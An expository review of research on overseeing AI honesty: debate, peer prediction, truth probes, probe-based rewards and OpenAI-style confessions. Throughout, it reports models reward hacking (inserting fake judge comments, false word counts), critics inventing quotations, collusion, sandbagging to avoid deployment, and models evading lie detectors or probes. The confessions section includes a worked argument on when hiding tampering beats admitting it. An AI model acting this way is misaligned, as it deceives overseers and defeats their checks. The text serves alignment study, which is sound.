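When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In this setting, lying was harder than refuting a lie. But this was probably due in part to the quotation checker, which gave the honest side evidence that nobody could fake.

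Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended tests of debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. That makes consultancy a fairly weak comparison, since a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time will mislead the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

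Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this handicap by letting each model argue for its own best answer. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They measured how well the judge sorted right solutions from wrong ones, weighting both kinds equally. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with the proposer alone, and made no difference in the other two.

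In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is a little disappointing, because in theory debate gets its power from long exchanges. On these problems, though, one good objection may have been enough.

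People seem to need the help of debate more than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single AI advocate made no significant difference. When several people judged by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

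The improvement is real, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the aim as a person fully understanding why an answer is correct, and most of these readers can't have reached that understanding. Among the study's AI judges, which started higher, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance.

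*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Having the judges debate doesn't necessarily help either. In *SLMJury (2026)*, no group of small models that debated whether an answer was correct did better than its strongest member alone.

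### Training models by debate

A judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments may do badly once a model has learned to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. In the basic version, one model, the solver, wrote a solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and received the remaining share.

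Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

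The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick them, because it earned reward only when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, although the extra round had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

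In a separate test, the DeepMind researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The model could learn to recognize wrong solutions accurately, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. This is a problem for the idea that the truth has a natural advantage. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, had a worse result on this point. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can work through a disputed step. The DeepMind researchers warn that false but plausible arguments may be much harder to spot on subjective questions.

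A related method, the prover-verifier game, trains a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. In the version Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024, the larger model sometimes has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes wrong ones that fool it. The verifier learns to tell them apart. This training makes the solutions easier to follow, but the verifier learns from problems with known answers, so the method needs ground truth from the start. Elasky and colleagues note that it is designed to produce clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

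### Scoring answers by what they predict

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest reports from people without an answer key or a judge who can evaluate the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026, ICLR) applies it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and each one's score depends on how much its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict the others' answers.

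For each pair of answers, one is the source, A_s, and the other is the target, A_t. The expert estimates the probability of the target answer before and after reading the source, and the source earns

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t).

Suppose the expert gives the target answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading the source. The source's score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If a misleading source lowers the probability to 0.1 instead, its score is about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair and every expert, then adds up each model's scores. The experts can also receive rewards under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, but in these experiments the researchers assumed that the experts were honest.

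The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict a poorly informed one more than the reverse. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't easily predict the right solution. If all the models and experts start from the same assumptions about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately even when the assumptions differ, as long as the groups of models and experts are large and varied enough.

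The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well. When the scores were used to detect deception, small experts did best against much larger models. The researchers' explanation is that an expert that can't solve the problem itself has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points.

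A strong expert can make the score useless. With an expert of half a billion parameters, scores correlated at 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct. Such correlations are always fairly low, because an answer is either right or wrong. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the correlation fell to −0.16, while direct verdicts from a judge of the same size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the method looks least useful for the kind of factual question people often ask chatbots.

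The other weakness is collusion, since the theorems cover only the case where one model lies and the others stay honest. In a test with four models and a seven-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once they made up half of the group. A smaller expert usually resisted even a deceptive majority. In the training experiment, only one of four copies of a model was told to deceive, so most were honest from the start.

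Peer prediction gives a graded score, is easy to repeat, and has as much practice material as there are questions. But its score measures the information that answers share, which matches the truth only if the truth is what the models have in common. If every model learned the same misconception from the same websites, their answers would predict one another very well, even if the models hadn't conspired. And if all of them swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew this, their scores would stay the same.

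### Looking for contradictions

Testers can also look for mistakes by asking a single model related questions. If it gives a 70 percent chance that the 2030 poverty rate will be lower than the 2020 rate and a 50 percent chance that it won't, testers know before 2030 that at least one of those numbers is wrong. The test would also catch the model trained by Damani and colleagues that assigned incompatible answers probabilities that added up to more than 1.

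Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to three tasks where people can't easily mark the answers. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal history. The chess engine was far stronger than the people testing it, but they could still show that it had made a mistake.

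These tests are easy to run, because a program can create related versions of almost any question. They can also give a graded score, such as the gap between two probabilities that should match. But passing them proves little about whether a model's answers are correct. A model that gives a 90 percent chance to an event and 10 percent to its opposite is consistent whether or not the event happens, and a model that always repeats the same popular mistake will never contradict itself. Rewarding consistency alone could therefore train a model to stick to its errors. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between a consistency-based score and the correctness of answers never exceeded 0.15.

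## The view that the model itself can supply the missing ground truth

An honest answer matches what the speaker believes, so the ground truth for honesty is the speaker's own beliefs. Nobody can directly inspect a human witness's beliefs, but developers can record every number that a language model computes while it answers. Some researchers try to read the model's beliefs from those numbers. Others ask the model to report on its own answer and reward it only for being candid.

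### Probes

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Once the model has processed a sentence, the activations at the last word must contain everything it will use to predict what comes next. If the model tracks whether the sentence is true, that information should be somewhere in those activations.

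The simplest tool for finding it is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0. A sentence with activations (2, 1) would give a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and one with activations (0.5, 2) would give a total of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

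Researchers choose the weights by running sentences they know to be true or false through the model and adjusting w and b until the probe's output matches the labels. The probe receives only the model's activations as input. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

The labels record what is true, though, and not what the model believes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and looked for a probe whose two probabilities behaved as the probabilities of opposite claims should. If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the one it gives the "No" statement,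 training reduces

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that always answers 50 percent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two 0.5s give 0.25, and two 0.9s give 1.45.

A probe that swaps true and false gets the same loss, so somebody still has to supply at least one known answer. The method first removes the most obvious difference between the paired statements, which is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No", and then finds whatever stands out most in what remains. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this need not be knowledge, which is a worse problem. For example, "most people in the West believe this" and "this is true and easy to look up" are also each roughly true of one statement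 in a pair and false of the other.

### When a reading counts as a belief

The usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work well on a language model. You can offer someone a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, and see which bet they take. Or you can pay them by a proper scoring rule, so that stating their real probability earns the most. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money, and that nobody knows whether it would care about it. (A developer can use the scoring rule as a training reward instead, as Damani and colleagues did, but only for questions with an answer key.)

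Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model and propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers similarly starts by assuming that people are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder subjects, such as monetary policy, for later. But this restricts the test to settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as acceptance by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that were very accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from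 over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

Truth can also coincide with whatever the model is about to say. If researchers fit a probe only on the model's truthful answers, they can't tell from those cases whether it has picked up the correct answer or the coming output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied this in a model that had learned to deceive through rewards. Probes fitted on its truthful answers could fail when it lied, but a probe whose training included lies could still recover the truth from its activations. This matters for lie detectors because they have to work when a model's statement differs from its belief.

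Coherence means that the probe's readings fit together. If the probe reads strong belief in "Paris is in France", it should read strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France", and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get about the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test this without an answer key. We don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but we know that the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues relied on a version of this condition, but their method shows that a probe can meet it without measuring belief.

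Uniformity is the condition that matters most for questions that nobody can check. It requires the same method of reading the model to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on the locations of cities would also work on claims about medicine. Without uniformity, researchers would need labelled answers in each new subject, which they don't have for these questions.

The evidence for this view isn't encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different weights. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a general truthfulness probe on citations written by the model Tülu-3-8B, some of them fabricated. Given one fabricated and one genuine citation, the probe ranked them correctly 43 percent of the time, no better than chance. A probe fitted on about 2,300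 citations did detect fabrication in citations from questions it had not trained on. So the model's activations did contain a signal, but finding it took labelled citations. A developer who wanted a probe to tell whether a model had checked a citation or guessed would probably have to build one for that purpose.

The last condition, use, is that the model draws on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. A model that misleads its user also needs accurate beliefs, so passing this test shows that the model has a belief to compare its statements with, but not whether it is honest.

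Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has states that meet all four conditions. If a model has no such states, they think it wouldn't be very useful to talk about its beliefs, and the target that honesty needs would not exist. But a probe doesn't have to find a belief to be useful in practice. It may be enough that the activations contain better information than the answer does.

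### Signals that the answer ignores

They often do. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe, for example, could still tell true from false in models that had learned to bluff. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something similar for questions that have no answer, or none in the text supplied. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the likeliest opening that commits to an answer and the likeliest one that admits ignorance, such as "I don't know". The difference is the model's margin, which is positive when the opening that commits to an answer scores higher.

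Across ten models and three sets of questions, this margin ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 81 percent of the time on average, so it did differ between the two kinds of question. But the margin was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, a share that ranged from 11 percent for one Qwen model to 41 percent for a small Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5 percent of its components. Components in earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and later ones counteract this, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so the improvement didn't come simply from abstaining more often.

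### Turning a probe into a reward

If a probe has better information than the model's answers, a developer can use it to score them. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried this on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, call the method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Its aim is to reduce hallucinations, which here means false or unsupported claims in long factual answers. It works like this:

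1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers to questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly five million claims and checked them. It found support for 65 percent and judged 23 percent unsupported. The remaining 12 percent were undecided, in some cases because two checks of the same claim disagreed.
2. The researchers showed Gemma its unsupported claims and had it maintain, retract or correct each one. Gemini graded the results. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right thing.
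3. They trained four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds claims in the text and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two grade corrections and retractions.
4. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the first two probes flag suspicious claims, and the model proposes several ways of dealing with each. A frozen copy of the original Gemma then reads each proposal. The score that a grading probe computes from the frozen copy's activations becomes the reward, after multiplication by marks for legibility and for being specific enough.

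These probes are small neural networks rather than linear probes, because whether a claim is false depends on its context. The researchers also steered training towards a mix of 60 percent corrections and 40 percent retractions. A retraction only has to withdraw the mistake, so it is much easier to get right than a correction, and without this target the model might have retracted everything.

The ground truth in this design still came from outside Gemma. Gemini determined which claims were false using web pages it found, and the probes learned to reproduce its verdicts. They could do this cheaply because Gemma's activations already contained much of the relevant information. Prasad and colleagues report that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and they conservatively estimated that having Gemini check everything during training would have cost $344,064.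 The probes were therefore about 90 times cheaper, though Gemini also had to check the five million claims at the start.

Hallucinations fell by 58 percent, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model is in use.

| Setup | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes flagging claims and its corrections inserted in the text | About 31% |
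| Trained model, with corrections kept outside the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted and the probes choosing the best of 32 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from correcting or retracting particular errors, after subtracting any harm this did. The largest part, 35 points, came indirectly, because the model made fewer mistakes after a correction appeared in the text. Either its later claims no longer built on the error, or the correction made it more careful. Much of this effect required no training, since the original Gemma got a 24.9-point fall in the same way, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work.

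The method is still far from a proof checker. The probes caught 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations. The model fixed 22 percent of those and properly retracted 36 percent, so it dealt with only about a third of all its hallucinations.

Still, the model didn't improve by saying less, a common failure in such training. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly moved, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its answers won 50.9 percent of 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini.

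One comparison tested whether reading a model's activations works better than asking the model. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, then selected one either by using probes or by having Gemma rate its own attempts from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often, even though both methods drew on the same model. Gemma's activations therefore contained a better ranking than the one it gave when asked. Goodfire suggests several reasons for such a gap: the model may not reliably identify whether the task calls for facts or invention, earlier training may have rewarded confident guesses, or the part of the network that checks facts may be poorly connected to the part that writes.

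An important weakness of the measurements is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini wrongly accepts a popular claim, the probes learn to accept it, the model gets rewarded for stating it, and the evaluation counts it as correct. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which guards better against Gemini's careless mistakes than against errors its web sources share.

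### Does training against a probe spoil it?

Many safety researchers think developers should never use a probe as a reward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". A probe is valuable as a monitor because training hasn't pushed the model to evade it. Once the reward depends on the probe, the model may learn to pass it while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. The developer then loses the monitor and may not notice.

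*The Obfuscation Atlas* distinguishes two ways a model can learn to deceive without triggering the probe. The model can keep producing deceptive text while its activations change so that they no longer trigger the probe. Or it can learn to produce deceptive text that does not trigger the probe, for instance because the text includes a justification.

Goodfire's reply mainly concerns the first. The reward probes run on the frozen copy, so the model in training can change its score only by writing something different. Goodfire also found that the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so they were still usable as monitors. The company concludes that changing behaviour was easier for the model than changing its representations.

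The frozen copy doesn't block the second way, since a model can still find wording that the copy's probes misjudge. The better evidence against this is that Gemini, not the probes, measured the fall in hallucinations. If the model had only learned to fool the probes, Gemini's verdicts should not have improved, and they were still improving slightly when training stopped at 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues concede that more optimization might change this.

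Other small-scale experiments support Goodfire. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a model with a billion parameters write five replies to each toxic comment. They trained it to prefer the reply a probe rated least toxic over the one rated most toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent. After training, the same probe still rated a toxic reply as more toxic than a harmless one 98 percent of the time, and a newly fitted probe did so 93 percent of the time. Oddly, when an ordinary text classifier had chosen the replies instead, the figure for a newly fitted probe was only 77 percent. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and call their results noisy. Toxicity is also easier to recognize than dishonesty.

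*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for changing the model's behaviour and kept refitting them as the model changed. The model's honesty score on MASK rose, and a fresh probe could detect the probed property about as well after training as before. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a fixed probe to filter out attempts in which a model kept displaying reasoning after it had settled on its answer. The behaviour became less common, and the probe still distinguished the two kinds of reasoning perfectly on a set of programming problems. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Fel and colleagues suggesting that a probe stays largely reliable as a reward as long as training can't use its inner workings to calculate how the activations should change.

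Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, showed that using a lie detector in training can produce either an honest model or one that lies undetected. They deliberately gave undetected lies the highest reward, as would happen with a user who prefers flattery and can't spot it. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, how freely the model could explore different answers, and how strongly training held it to its original behaviour. *The Obfuscation Atlas* likewise reports honest models when the penalty for detection and the hold on the original behaviour were strong enough. It also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can shift activations away from the patterns a probe was trained to recognise, even if no probe is part of the reward.

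So using a probe as a reward doesn't always ruin the probe. But the favourable experiments were short, mostly used small models, and tested behaviour that the models had no strong incentive to keep. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether their favourable settings would be practical for the largest models, which developers tend to let move further from their starting point during training.

### A second report with its own reward

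A developer can also ask the model itself. But ordinary training uses the same reward for both the work and what the model says about it, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it will usually score lower than one that cheats and says nothing.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. After the model answers, it receives a prompt to write a report, called a confession. The report lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer met each, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn a second one for admitting it.

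The judge of the confessions has no answer key and can be fooled, like the judge of the answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty may pay anyway. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. The model does best by cheating. In the confession, it can then deny the trick or admit it. Let d be the chance that the judge accepts the denial, and a the chance that the judge accepts the admission. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one 0, honesty earns more whenever

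a > d.

The model should confess if the judge accepts true admissions more often than it believes false denials. Even a weak judge can meet this condition. If it believes half of all false denials, for example, it only has to accept more than half of true admissions. That should be easy here, because the model can point to the line of code that fools the tests, and the judge only has to check that line.

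OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge often believed it. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing answers that broke the rules. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every violation. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences with word counts and that the first one didn't seem to have 12 words.

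This is good evidence for the argument, because the same judge scored both outputs and they moved in opposite directions. But the case is about as favourable to the argument as one could choose, because the model's reasoning showed that it doubted its own counts, and a judge that can't check a long letter may still be able to check one sentence when the confession draws attention to it.

### Results by type of misbehaviour

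OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks meant to make it cheat, scheme, hallucinate or break instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4 percent is out of all cases, including those with no violation. OpenAI reports that nearly all of these misses came from real confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning first.

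Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A separate model sorted the confessions by whether they named the misbehaviour as the reason for failing an objective, mentioned it only elsewhere, expressed doubt about whether it happened, left it out, or denied it. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, since it rarely accused itself even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

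Most of the tests showed this improvement, but results seemed to get worse on the one for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 percent, which gives it a reason to get questions wrong. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

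That explanation is only partly reassuring. A confession such as "I gave wrong answers" describes what the model did but omits its motive, which would worry a developer most. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter pointed out that the model had disclosed more before training, and that this was one of the few settings where researchers had other evidence of its motive. If confession training made models more open about cheating on tests but less open about other things, developers might not notice, because they mainly look for cheating. One of the OpenAI researchers agreed that confessions are better at showing what a model did than why. Finding the reason usually takes an experiment, such as running the same test without the threat to see whether the score goes up.

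The same limit applies to the question "Did you check that citation or guess?" A model may truthfully report that it opened the source but lack the information to tell whether the source affected its answer.

An admission can be wrong too. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to six, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made no such mistakes. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden goal confessed in detail to having one, and the wording of the question largely determined what it confessed. None of these models had the OpenAI training that penalizes false admissions if the judge catches them. But these results show that even a confession that sounds sincere needs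 evidence.

Confession training also changes the network that writes the answers, so it could in principle affect them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model works, so that training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A confession comes from the same network that produced the answer, so it can draw on information that the written reasoning left out. But its fixed format covers only what developers thought to ask about, while a chain of thought may contain something they never expected. When a monitor was tested on detecting particular influences on an answer, it often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though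 confessions sometimes helped. Confessions are meant to reveal misbehaviour, and they come too late to prevent it.

### When the model reports nothing wrong

The main objection, which several people raised in the same online discussion, is that there is no admission to check when a model writes "I followed every instruction". To verify that report, the judge has to search the entire answer for violations, which is the task it couldn't do well enough in the first place. A model could also report a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. Critics noted that this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, because a model that reports whatever its judge would believe can score at least as well as one that reports what it knows.

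One of them gave a numerical example. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a way that is hard to detect and hard to explain. If the confession doesn't mention the tampering, the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing it. If the confession does describe it, the judge has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the description and marking the report as inaccurate. Admitting the tampering then succeeds 95 percent of the time (a = 0.95 in the earlier condition), and hiding it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time (d = 0.999). The model does better by keeping quiet, even though the judge is good at recognizing honest admissions.

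As a remedy, the same critic suggested adding a bonus based on how serious the worst accurately confessed fault is. If an accepted report normally earns 1 and the bonus is B, an honest admission earns a(1 + B) on average. With the numbers above, a bonus of just over 0.05 would make honesty the better strategy. If the judge understood only 20 percent of such admissions, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A large bonus is risky, though, because a weak judge might reward a model for confessing to serious faults that it doesn't have. Bottman and Oblomkov's models started to report bugs in good programs when the reward for finding one was too high.

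The OpenAI researcher replied that a model can rely on concealment only if it predicts the judge almost perfectly. If it is at all unsure, the safer choice is to admit the fault and supply the evidence. OpenAI was also working to make the judge harder to predict, by giving it more computing time than the model it judges, and to penalize heavily any report that omits tampering or a judgement call. A model can report that a case was difficult without knowing the right way to handle it, so developers can train it to report such cases every time.

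How well this answers the objection depends on the chance of detection. In the critic's example, a penalty K for a concealed fault lowers the expected reward for hiding to 0.999 − 0.001K, which falls below 0.95 only when K is greater than 49. A penalty 49 times the ordinary reward would make training depend heavily on the rare cases in which the judge notices something, including cases where it is mistaken. Giving the judge more computing time would help more. If it caught just over 5 percent of concealed tampering, honesty would have the higher expected reward without any extra penalty.

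Developers could also plant known ways to cheat, so that the judge can recognize even a subtle fault that the model conceals. They would then have to hope that a model which confesses to planted cheats also confesses to the ones nobody planted. The critic accepted that confessions would probably work well for blatant cheating by current models, but had doubts about models capable enough to tell which omissions no judge will find. The OpenAI researcher conceded that a model that could foresee this perfectly might well learn to exploit that foresight.

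## First point of disagreement: how much error a check can contain

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If a model gets 10 percent of its attempts right, then out of 1,000 attempts the check accepts the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the accepted answers are right. On a harder question, where only 1 percent of attempts are right, the same check accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. In general, if s is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong ones that the check accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

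s / (s + (1 − s) × f).

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if f = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, if f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |

Harder questions need more exact checks. This is why Lean's kernel is so useful for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, where almost every attempted proof fails. Other checks often become less accurate as questions get harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks. In one study, a language model that marked answers without an answer key rejected 0.6 percent of the right answers to the easiest quarter of questions and 49 percent of those to the hardest quarter.

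Few subjects have a check as reliable as Lean's kernel, so in most of them, training truthfulness with checks requires fallible ones to be good enough. Sceptics say that a model optimized against a check will learn to exploit whatever errors it contains. The calculation alone doesn't settle this, because training compares answers with one another. Even when only 1 percent of attempts are right, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.05 on average, so training still favours right answers. As the model improves, the share of right attempts, s, rises and the accepted answers become more reliable. But this assumes that f, the rate at which the check accepts wrong answers, stays at 5 percent during training. Whether it does depends on what causes the errors.

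### Errors that average out

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a check's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. When errors are random, a wrong answer that passes still gets reinforced, but the next one like it will probably fail. The wrong answers that pass have nothing in common that the model could learn to reproduce.

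Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do to training with GRPO. They define J as the share of right answers that the check accepts minus the share of wrong ones. A check that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.7. On average, a wrong answer earns 0.2 and a right one 0.2 + 0.7. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, which removes the 0.2 that both receive, so only the 0.7 affects training. If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then in their simplified model it changes at the rate

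dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative. If J is above zero, errors die out eventually, and if it is below zero, they take over. Random errors that leave J positive make training slower but don't change where it ends. (If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because the model never produces a right answer to reinforce.)

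When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python, it improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, as predicted. But training stops after a limited time, so errors that only slow learning can still lower the final score. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were right answers rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong answers accepted, compared with 20.8 under the original tests.

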